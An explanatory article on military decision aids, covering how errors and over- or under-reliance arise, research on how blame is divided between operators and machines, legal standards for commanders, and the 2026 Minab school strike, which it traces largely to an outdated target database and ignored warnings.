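# Blame and Distrust of Military Decision Aids After Battlefield Errors

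## What military decision aids do and how people can misjudge them

A military decision aid, which many writers call a decision-support system, gives a person information or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Its output can be a track on a radar screen, a label such as "hostile", an alert, a map coordinate or a list of targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists possible uses that include choosing whom or what to attack and deciding whom to detain and for how long. Crews have worked for decades with some aids, such as Aegis, the US Navy's combat system for warships, and Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system. Others, such as the American targeting platform Maven, use recent AI.

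People can misjudge a decision aid by acting on output that is wrong or dismissing output that is right. After an attack on the wrong target, they may also disagree about which mistake was made. An aid is a chain of equipment, records and people, so it helps to trace one piece of information through it before asking who or what went wrong.

### From the sensor to the decision

When an aircraft comes within range of a warship, the ship's radar measures its direction and distance every few seconds, and another receiver picks up the code from its transponder. Software combines the radar echoes into a track, attaches the code and calculates the aircraft's speed and height. These readings mean little on their own, so the software checks them against an onboard database of airline timetables, friendly aircraft codes and the radio emissions of known enemy types, then assigns a label. The display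 shows the label as a symbol with a few numbers beside it. An operator reads the symbol, weighs it against whatever else is known and reports to a commander, who decides whether to warn the aircraft, wait or fire.

Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data*, describes the same route in the Army's vocabulary. Data are raw observations. Adding context turns them into information, and analysing what that information implies for the operation turns it into knowledge. Understanding is a grasp of the situation that lets someone act. Staff sections used to do most of this conversion by hand, one after another. Pfaff argues that when AI does the sorting and matching, staff spend less time assembling the picture and more time testing what it means. This can save a lot of time. The first director of the Maven project, quoted in CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What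 Does It Do?*, estimated that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time just getting the data together.

The drawback of these aids is that people enter the decision late. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an analyst who receives a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the damage to civilians nearby. The analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the new option uses a munition with a larger blast. Officers still weigh the risk and authorise the strike, but the software has already determined which targets appear on the list and in what order, and no one may have looked at the candidates it left out.

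### Rules, learned patterns and language models

How far an operator can check an output depends on how the software produces it. Older aids mostly apply rules that engineers wrote down. Pfaff's example is the collision-avoidance system in airliners, which detects that two aircraft are converging and instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. A rule for the warship might be to flag any aircraft that sends no friendly code, leaves the airline corridor and descends towards the ship. Even if the rule is a poor one, an engineer can find the line of code that made it flag a particular aircraft.

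In machine learning, engineers collect examples, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers until the program's outputs match the examples well enough. This works on material for which no one could write rules, such as drone video. The software also picks out which features matter without a person choosing them, as ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) points out. The typical weakness is what *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) calls a context shift, in which the system meets conditions that differ from its training examples. For example, a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston might do badly in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. Operators can sometimes see that performance has dropped, but often the system keeps producing labels that look the same as before.

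Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text by calculating which fragment of a word is likely to come next. Probasco and colleagues warn that these models can produce false statements in a confident tone and made-up reasons for a recommendation that tend to fit what the user expects. Pfaff adds that a planning tool built on such a model will produce a plausible marching time instead of a computed one if it cannot calculate distances and terrain.

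When a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) labels an object in an image as a tank, a person can check the label by looking at the image. A plan of attack recommended by a language model can't be checked this way. Pfaff notes that a plan that fails may still have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeds may have rested on bad reasoning. A figure like "right 95 times in 100" therefore makes good sense for labels but little for plans or guesses about an enemy's intentions, because the right answer often can't be known even afterwards.

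### Five places where an error can enter

Each stage of the warship example can go wrong while all the others work.

| Where the error enters | What it might look like | Did "the AI" fail? |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The database holds last season's timetable, so a scheduled airliner looks unscheduled | Only loosely: the software worked as designed on a wrong record |
| Processing | The software attaches one aircraft's code to another aircraft's track | Yes |
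| Display | A label that rests on weak evidence looks the same as a near-certain one | The aid did, though the model inside it may not have |
| Reading | The operator reads off the numbers of a neighbouring contact | No |
| Decision | The commander has a correct report, understands it and still chooses badly | No |

"The AI failed" can thus refer to any of the first three rows, but it is false in the last two. The difference matters in practice because each fault needs its own fix. Retraining a model, for example, does not update an old timetable or make a screen show uncertainty.

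Bad data has several causes. Records go stale because someone did not update them, so data errors often originate with a person or an organisation. Rosen and Anderson-Samways add that an enemy may deliberately feed false signals to the sensors or corrupt a model's training data. Probasco and colleagues mention that some units have poor communications and report little, while a single busy sensor elsewhere floods the system, which skews the combined picture towards whatever that sensor can detect.

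Display errors are the easiest to overlook, because every item on the screen can be true. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes how an airliner crew approaching Cali, Colombia, in 1995 typed part of a beacon's code and took the first entry in the resulting list, which was a beacon near Bogotá, behind them. Plausibly both the list was bad and the choice was careless, and the border between the third and fourth rows will often be disputed in this way. It seems natural to look to the operator for the cause if one trained operator in a thousand misreads a screen, and to the designer if one in five does.

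Showing users more information about how an aid reached its output does not necessarily help them judge it. When an aid merges several sources into one output, the user cannot see whether the sources agreed. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested the effect of showing this. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with the help of an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with an assessment of the specifications. The researchers arranged the cases so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. People who saw them agree followed the advice more often, although agreement did not make the advice more likely to be right. People who saw them conflict decided much as they would have without that information. The study is limited evidence about military aids, because pricing cars is very different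 from combat and because conflict between sources in real systems usually does signal a problem.

### Four outcomes of advice

A decision aid's output can be right or wrong, and the person who receives it can follow it or not. Mishra and colleagues use standard names for the four combinations.

| | The person follows the output | The person rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is right** | Correct adherence | Detrimental overriding |
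| **The output is wrong** | Detrimental adherence | Corrective overriding |

The main terms in this field describe patterns across such a table. *Automation bias* is relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, which leads to too much detrimental adherence. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms: errors of commission, which are acting on incorrect output, and errors of omission, which are failing to act because the aid gave no alert. (Researchers who study alarms use *compliance* for acting when the aid gives an alert and *reliance*, in a narrow sense, for holding off when it gives none.) *Algorithm aversion* is rejecting an aid's output in favour of human judgment even though the aid is more accurate. *Disuse* is broader and covers ignoring, overriding or switching off an aid that would have helped, for any reason, including a crew's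 irritation with false alarms.

None of these can be determined from a single attack, because investigating it gives only one observation in one cell of the table. People who sensibly follow a very good aid will occasionally follow it into a mistake, and those who sensibly doubt a poor one will occasionally reject a correct output.

*Calibrated trust* is trust that matches how accurate the aid is at the task in hand. It should vary with the task because the same aid may be excellent over open sea and mediocre near a busy airport. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance, in its everyday sense, as observable behaviour. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Of the 22 experiments they reviewed, 20 had novices as participants, so the results may not apply to trained crews.

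An early Army Research Laboratory report shows that people can rely on an aid too much or too little in much the same task. Dzindolet and colleagues showed students about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and asked them to judge whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. In one experiment, an aid displayed "present" or "absent" before the students answered, and was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time depending on the group. The students' error rate was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. In other experiments, the students saw the aid's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether their own answers or the aid's would earn them canteen coupons. Even among those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81 per cent chose their own. Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the difference between the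 experiments to whether students saw the aid's answer before or after giving their own. They may be right, but judging each slide is also a different task from making a single choice at the end, so the order may not fully explain the results.

Suppose the first pair of error rates applied to an aid that is right 90 times in 100. Treating the rates as plain proportions gives only a rough estimate, because the original calculation was more complicated. Over 1,000 slides, students would go wrong about 27 times by following the aid and about 117 times by going against it. A good aid gives people far more chances to reject good advice than to follow bad advice, so rejecting good advice can cause more errors in total even if it is less likely on each occasion.

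The aid does not necessarily cause the errors people make while using it, since they might have made the same mistakes alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore proposes a stricter measure, which requires recording the person's first answer before the advice arrives. Over-reliance means abandoning a correct first answer for wrong advice, and under-reliance means keeping a wrong first answer despite correct advice. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses this kind of measure for teams answering questions with AI help. The teams missed 3.9 per cent of the opportunities for help, and wrong advice misled them in 1.7 per cent of the cases where they were right at first.

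### An invented example: labelling aircraft

Suppose the warship's aid labels every aircraft "hostile" or "not hostile" and is right 95% of the time, while the operator, working alone, is right 85% of the time. The example assumes for now that each is equally accurate on hostile and harmless aircraft and that their mistakes are independent, meaning that the aid is no more likely to err on aircraft that fool the operator than on others. Over 10,000 aircraft, the two compare as follows.

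| | Operator's own judgment right | Operator's own judgment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Aid right** | 8,075 | 1,425 |
| **Aid wrong** | 425 | 75 |

An operator who always follows the aid makes 500 errors, while one who always ignores it makes 1,500. An operator who could tell whether they or the aid was right every time they disagreed would make only 75, and that possibility is the usual argument for keeping a person in the process.

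The operator and the aid disagree about 1,850 aircraft, and the aid is right about 1,425 of those, or 77 per cent. This is hard for the operator to believe, because a label that contradicts one's own judgment looks like the machine's mistake. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, overriding helps only in cases where the aid is wrong more than half the time, so the operator needs a specific sign of trouble, such as a garbled transponder code. Confidence is a good reason to override only if it tracks the aid's mistakes. People seem to find it difficult to identify these cases. Mishra and colleagues cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. In the aircraft example, that would mean more than 500 errors.

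Some of these assumptions are generous. A simple error count gives the same weight to calling an airliner hostile as to calling an attacker harmless, though the consequences differ. The 95 per cent figure covers all labels together, and the share of "hostile" labels that are right depends on how many of the aircraft are hostile. The person's mistakes and the machine's are probably not independent, since the same poor radar return can cause errors in both. If they were both wrong about 300 aircraft instead of 75, the aid would be right in 86 per cent of disagreements, and a person who judged every disagreement correctly would still make 300 errors.

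## Who gets blamed when a person and a machine err together

Several people and at least one machine usually contribute to a mistaken attack. Someone maintained the database, someone designed the display, an operator read it and a commander gave the order. Blaming one of them means choosing one cause among many, and psychologists can explain fairly well how people make that choice.

### Cause, intention, duty and capacity

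A common starting point is the Path Model of Blame, by the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues. In this model, people first ask whether someone caused the harm and, if so, whether that person meant to. If the harm was deliberate, blame depends on the person's reasons, so a soldier who fires on an attacker may not be blamed at all. If it was accidental, blame depends on whether the person was obliged to prevent it and whether they were able to.

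Hardly anyone means to hit the wrong target, so arguments about blame for errors made with decision aids are mostly about who had the duty and the capacity to prevent them. An operator who mistakenly read the numbers for a neighbouring contact had a duty to read the right ones and could have done so. If the screen showed a weak guess and a near-certainty in the same way, the operator had the same duty but much less capacity to meet it, so some of the blame should move to the designer.

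The model is good at predicting who gets more blame but rather bad at predicting how much. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm, such as the loss of a company's files. The jurors answered yes-or-no questions about each party's cause, duty and capacity, then divided the fault in percentages. When they thought one party had more of the duty and capacity to prevent the harm than another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent if the percentages were shuffled at random. When the answers about two parties were identical, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time, against 27 per cent for shuffled shares.

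Machines are hard to place in this scheme, because they can cause harm but few people think they have obligations. In an early study, *It's the Computer's Fault*, Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students about two imagined computer errors. In one, a medical system gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a hiring system rejected a qualified applicant. Although 83 per cent of the students thought that computers make decisions or have intentions, only about 21 per cent consistently blamed the computer.

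The students' reasons suggest that blaming the computer meant something different to them from blaming a person. When they blamed the computer, 96 per cent of their reasons were that it had been involved in the events leading to the harm. When they blamed a designer, operator or administrator, 80 per cent of their reasons were that the person had fallen short of a reasonable standard, for example through negligence. At most six students blamed the computer in any one case, so the percentages are shaky, and all of them had 1995 computers in mind.

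### The moral buffer and the moral crumple zone

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argues that a computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that distances people psychologically from the consequences of their actions. The screen keeps the victims out of sight. The aid looks like an authority, so operators come to feel that it is in charge, and it becomes one more member of a group in which nobody feels fully responsible. An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar worry in the military, that the more easily personnel can blame their aids, the less care they will take to prevent mistakes.

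Much of Cummings's evidence that decision aids weaken their users' sense of responsibility was indirect. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, as Cummings reports them, 70 per cent of participants refused to give electric shocks to a person they could see, but only 35 per cent refused when the person was in a remote place. That finding concerns distance from the victim, and no machine was giving advice. In a more relevant flight-simulator experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, participants who had to justify their strategies and results made fewer errors of both omission and commission with an automated aid. Having to justify their decisions apparently makes people check the aid more carefully, but this doesn't show that the aid had weakened their sense of responsibility.

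The rival idea is the "moral crumple zone" (Elish, 2019, *Moral Crumple Zones*), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Elish argues that in an accident with a complex automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame despite having had little control, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators inferred it from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to human error. The presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a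 minor incident.

Patriot crews in the Iraq war are a natural military case for the path model. Cummings notes that when the system shot down two allied aircraft and killed three pilots, operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using confusing displays and with too little training. Under this model, they had a duty to stop the launch but very little capacity to do so.

Elish chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so they don't show how common it is. The operators at Three Mile Island did make a serious mistake, and it is hard to say how much of the blame they deserved.

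The moral buffer and the crumple zone are also less opposed than they look, because the moral buffer is mainly about how operators feel and how carefully they act, while the crumple zone is about whom other people blame afterwards. An operator could feel hardly responsible before an attack and take nearly all the blame after it. The real conflict is over whether a machine's involvement reduces or increases the blame on the person.

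### How people divide blame in imagined cases

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that working with a machine adds to the blame a person receives. Across four studies, 1,801 people read about a two-member team at a bank that had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. The other team member was either a colleague or an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member was at fault. Participants used a slider to divide responsibility between the two. Some imagined being on the team, and others judged an employee from outside.

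| Study | Whom participants judged | Share for the human, AI partner | Share for the same human, human partner | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people), serious harm | An employee | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2, minor harm | An employee | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | An employee | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
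| 4 | Themselves | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size *d* is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so most of these effects are moderate.

Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the result to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as a constrained tool that follows instructions, so they saw the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the decision. In the second study, this perception statistically accounted for a little under half of the effect. Participants also thought the AI had less of a mind than a colleague, but that difference did not explain how they divided responsibility.

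Participants disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When both team members were human, most people split responsibility fairly evenly. With an AI partner, answers in the second study were about twice as spread out in the case of serious harm, so a fair number of participants must still have put most of the responsibility on the machine. In the first study, even the average participant gave the AI slightly more than half. The researchers did not preregister the studies, meaning they did not publicly fix their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

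The extra responsibility given to the human may also not be a mistake. Nyilasy and colleagues treat an even split as the right answer because the story gave no reason to blame one culprit more than the other. But a participant might think that the AI did half of the damage and that the human should answer for all of it, since only the human can apologise, explain or lose a job. If so, the result is not evidence of a crumple zone, in which a person gets more blame than their control over the outcome justifies.

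Experiments that vary how much the machine decides help explain why studies of blame and AI have had mixed results. People seem to put more blame on the human or machine that chose the harmful method. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. Participants rated the user's and the AI's blame separately, from 0 to 100. When the user had told the AI to make money by hacking, the user received 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI had chosen hacking, the user received 50 and the AI 74. Letting the AI choose the goal as well made almost no further difference.

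A decision aid by definition leaves the choice to a person, which suggests that people will mostly blame that person. It is less clear how they would assign blame if the aid built the list of targets from which an officer picks, because the software would then have made part of the choice. None of the experiments described here included such a case.

Carro and Lagnado also found that adding the AI's developer to the story lowered participants' ratings of how much the user had caused the harm, but did not lower their ratings of the AI. This may be part of how crumple zones form, since the first reports of an accident seldom mention a designer, trainer or procurement office, and the operator is easy to blame when they are left out.

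Only one set of experiments concerns a military attack. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how autonomous a drone system was and asked how much blame its operator deserved when a mistake killed civilians. People blamed the operator less when the system was more autonomous.

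This counts against a strong version of the crumple zone, in which the operator takes the blame however little control they had. A weaker version could still be true, in which blame falls more slowly than control does, but testing it would require measuring how much control the operator really had. The result also doesn't contradict the bank studies, because Zwald and colleagues compared machines with more and less autonomy, whereas Nyilasy and colleagues compared a machine with a human colleague. An operator might get less blame with a highly autonomous drone than with a simple one, and still get more than if another soldier had given the same bad advice.

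A court-martial can't punish software, so any blame people would like to put on the aid must go elsewhere or disappear. To study where it goes, Nguyen and colleagues first let mock jurors divide fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. In at least one case, 36 per cent gave the AI a share. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

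One juror at first gave the victim 10 per cent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. If the company had simply taken over the AI's share, the new division would have been 10, 55 and 35. Instead, the juror ended with 25 for the victim, 30 for the company and 45 for the user, which moved the AI's share and some of the company's onto the victim and the user. By the rule that the company should absorb the AI's whole share, blame leaked to the victim or the user in 73 per cent of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI. A more lenient rule divides the AI's share among the other three in proportion to their original shares, which in this example gives about 12, 47 and 41. By that rule, blame still leaked in 27 per cent of answers.

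In an armed force, the deployer would be the command that fielded the aid, and the user would be its operator. If the pattern carries over, an inquiry that rules out blaming the software will tend to shift some of that blame to the operator without anyone intending it. The effect would probably be modest, since the jurors originally assigned the AI no fault in three quarters of their answers.

### When the person has something to lose

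A participant who accepts responsibility for an imaginary loan faces no consequences, but an officer under investigation may lose a career or go to prison. Even without consequences, people go easier on themselves. In the fourth study by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants paired with an AI gave themselves 56 points of responsibility, while observers gave a person in the same position 64. With a human partner, the figures were 45 and 55. People therefore excused themselves by eight to ten points, about as much as having an AI partner instead of a human one raised the scores. A real threat of punishment would probably increase the self-excusing but not the effect of the AI partner. If so, officers would blame the machine more than these studies suggest. This is a guess, because no experiment here put anyone's rank or liberty at risk.

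The closest evidence is *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), a laboratory experiment with real money at a German university. Participants could delegate a task that affected other people to either a human or a machine, and others then judged them on the result. When the outcome was bad, those who had delegated to a machine escaped some of the blame, while those who had delegated to a person did not. The excuse that Cummings worried about therefore seems to work, at least for someone who has handed over the whole task. Yet participants delegated to machines about as often as to people, so they don't appear to have chosen machines to avoid blame. The sums were small, though, and people may plan their excuses more carefully when they have more to fear.

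People can also misplace blame when nobody has a reason to shift it. For *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) recruited 30 video-game players to command a carrier group in a naval game and analysed the results of 26. Every minute, one AI adviser suggested how many aircraft to use for defence, and another suggested how many to send against the enemy carrier. The players earned more if they scored well, so they had a reason to find out what was going wrong.

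The timing of the defence mattered most. Launching defenders late and a few at a time tended to produce the best scores, but the defence adviser recommended launching them at once and in batches. After a bad game, many players kept the same defensive approach and attacked later instead, which made less difference. Those who changed their defence after a heavy loss tended to become more cautious, which was usually the wrong change.

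Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong decisions, and often the wrong adviser, because several other decisions were made before each one affected the score. They infer this from how people played, not from whom the players said they blamed, so holding aircraft back after a defeat could have been ordinary caution rather than blame. Still, military aids pose the same difficulty, since an attack may follow hours of sensor readings, labels and staff decisions, and the person at the end sees only the result.

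### The legal standard for a commander's decision

The law of armed conflict gives commanders a reason to blame the aid. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, sets out the main rules. Attackers may target only military objectives and must do everything feasible to verify that a target is one. The United States accepts that attackers meet the first obligation if they act on a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is lawful, because commanders can act only on the information they have at the time. A sincere but negligently formed belief is not enough, though it may reduce the commander's culpability.

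A war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge, so an honest mistake about a target does not qualify. According to Just Security, dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, is a more realistic charge. Prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it.

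Under these rules, it matters a great deal to the person who gave the order whether the error was theirs or the machine's. Suppose the warship in the earlier example shoots down an airliner. If the aid had labelled the aircraft "hostile" and nothing else looked wrong, the commander's belief was probably reasonable. If the aid had labelled it "not hostile" and the commander overrode the label on a hunch, the belief is much harder to defend. A commander who overrode the label therefore has an interest in describing the display as confusing or the label as doubtful. That description may be sincere, since people who fear punishment may remember a screen as less clear than it was.

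Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, review research on hindsight showing that people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. An investigator who knows that the aircraft was an airliner will find the warning signs more obvious than they were to the crew. The legal standard is meant to prevent this by limiting the question to what the commander could have known, so evidence of what the aid displayed is a fair part of the defence.

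Blaming the aid has its own legal risks. Just Security argues that commanders can't delegate responsibility for verification to an algorithm, so a commander who blames the output may be asked why nobody checked it. The excuse is much stronger for an air-defence crew with seconds to decide than for planners with weeks to study a fixed building, because the crew has less time to check. Officers may prefer to blame the aid, but an armed force that wants to keep using it has some reason to blame the people who used it. After Minab, officials said that an AI tool was unlikely to be the source of the error.

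Sometimes such a defence is legitimate because the output really was wrong. If the database contained a false record that the crew could not check, a commander who says so is giving the correct explanation. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a useful test: asking whether the same bad outcome would have occurred if a human had decided without the AI. They developed it for systems that decide easy cases alone and refer hard ones to a person, but it also works for decision aids.

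In the invented aircraft example, an operator who always follows the aid makes 500 errors. Working alone, the operator would have avoided 425 of them, so the aid made the difference in 85 per cent. The operator would have made the other 75 anyway. If that number were 300, the aid would have made the difference in 40 per cent. The test shows who changed the outcome, but not whether the operator should have noticed that something was wrong.

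The excuse is much weaker for an operator who ignores the aid, because the aid displayed the right label in 95 per cent of that operator's errors. An investigator can discover this only if the system stored what it displayed. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 work on command judgment, warns against confusing such records with accountability. It describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct how a system reached an output, and accountability as a person's obligation to answer for the consequences. A log can prove that the label read "not hostile" when the commander fired, but someone still has to judge whether the commander had good reason to disbelieve it.

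## The Minab school strike of 2026 and the dispute over what went wrong

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) base, part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to that base. American forces were using the Maven targeting platform that day, so people soon asked whether an AI had chosen the school as a target. The records that could settle this are still secret, and most public knowledge of the error comes from officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

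### How many people died

Airwars (2026), an organisation that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. This is probably the most reliable count, because Airwars includes a name from an official list in its minimum death count only if it also finds an independent source for that name.

Most of the higher death tolls date from the first weeks. Iranian state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 adults. On 11 March, Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel (2026), in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, reported at least 165 civilian deaths. A week later, Amnesty International (2026) reported 168 deaths, more than 100 of them children. On 9 April, according to Airwars, the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the toll from 168 to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver,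 a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Since the earlier total was 168 people, the figure of 168 children may have come from confusing the number of children with the total killed. A United Nations mission later counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

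Amnesty also found that missiles directly hit the school and 12 other structures in the IRGC compound. This suggests that the missiles landed where they were aimed and that the mistake was in choosing the target.

### What the Pentagon has and has not published

The Pentagon had published no findings as of 26 November 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). An official who was not authorized to speak publicly told Bowman and colleagues that by 11 March a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for operations in the Middle East, has gone no further in public than testifying that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

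On 19 May, Cooper told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Members of Congress say that the investigating general, who came from outside Centcom, had already submitted a first version in April. About two dozen Democratic senators later demanded an unclassified account but did not receive one.

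As of early July, nobody had ordered a second, more routine inquiry, the last of three stages in which the military normally assesses the damage after a notable strike. In this stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) usually goes through all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that analysts finished the first two stages within a week and that these pointed to American responsibility.

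Cohen's sources attribute this to politics. A year earlier, a DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. One source said the Pentagon was in "damage control" after Minab. A US official said instead that the independent investigation replaced the third stage because the strike needed to be examined by people who had no part in it. That argument is reasonable, since the DIA oversees the target databases and would have been examining its own work, but it is less convincing because the independent investigation has not been released.

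### What Maven does and where Claude came in

The Maven Smart System is a platform from the software company Palantir. Hudson reports that it analyses data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify potential targets, and that it supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it also helps to choose the weapons. Cooper said in a March video message, covered by The Truth International's *US confirms AI tools used in Iran war*, that such tools sift data in seconds and that humans always make the final decision.

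Maven mainly changed the pace of targeting. In the first 24 hours of the war, it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures have little to do with Minab, because none of the detailed accounts describes software misreading an image. The database had the building's location right, and the mistake was about who used it.

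Claude, Anthropic's large language model, worked inside or alongside Maven, and accounts of its role conflict. The Wall Street Journal, cited in Olson's *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (2026), reported that Centcom used it for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. heise's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concludes that a chatbot apparently was not decisive in selecting the target.

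The Decoder's figure is close to the number of targets that Maven as a whole helped to strike, so someone may have credited the language model with the work of the entire platform. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in this strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

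According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. "Recommended" could mean that the software itself classified the building as military, or that it retrieved an entry that had been in the target database for a decade and put it on a list. The second seems much more likely given the rest of the evidence.

The military itself may not know exactly what the software contributed. When Airwars asked about a death in American strikes in February 2024, a spokesperson replied that the military cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If the same is true of Minab, even a full investigation might not be able to reconstruct what the screens displayed.

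### How a school stayed in the target database

The American database record that led to the strike still listed the site as an IRGC facility, which had once been roughly right. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base in one compound. By 2016, a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that an outdoor play area appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. Images from December 2025 show dozens of children playing in the yard.

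In 2019, at least one intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached commanders. The Decoder, summarising a Los Angeles Times report, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database. That report seems to be Bloomberg's work, because it includes the DIA's reply to Bloomberg. The Wall Street Journal's *Обо всем знали* (2026), a Russian translation dated 28 June, also credits Bloomberg with the findings. These accounts therefore probably come from a single investigation.

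The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), automates more of the work but is years behind schedule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. An analyst who saw a playground in 2019 would have had to get the change into MIDB separately, and it is unclear whose job that was.

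As the war approached, analysts tried to update thousands of records. In *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 袁 (2026) relays CNN's account that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets and that analysts updated the most threatening ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft. This order was sensible because launchers can move overnight, but it left fixed sites, which had the oldest records, until last. When the war began, analysts had not updated the entry for the base beside the school.

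Both databases displayed warnings that the Iranian records needed updating before use. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a detailed paraphrase of CNN's report of 7 July, explains that a target could go on a strike list only with a senior officer's approval. Senior commanders approved the lists anyway. Two of CNN's three sources said the reason was "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

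American doctrine also includes an optional check called target vetting, which tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it carried out this vetting.

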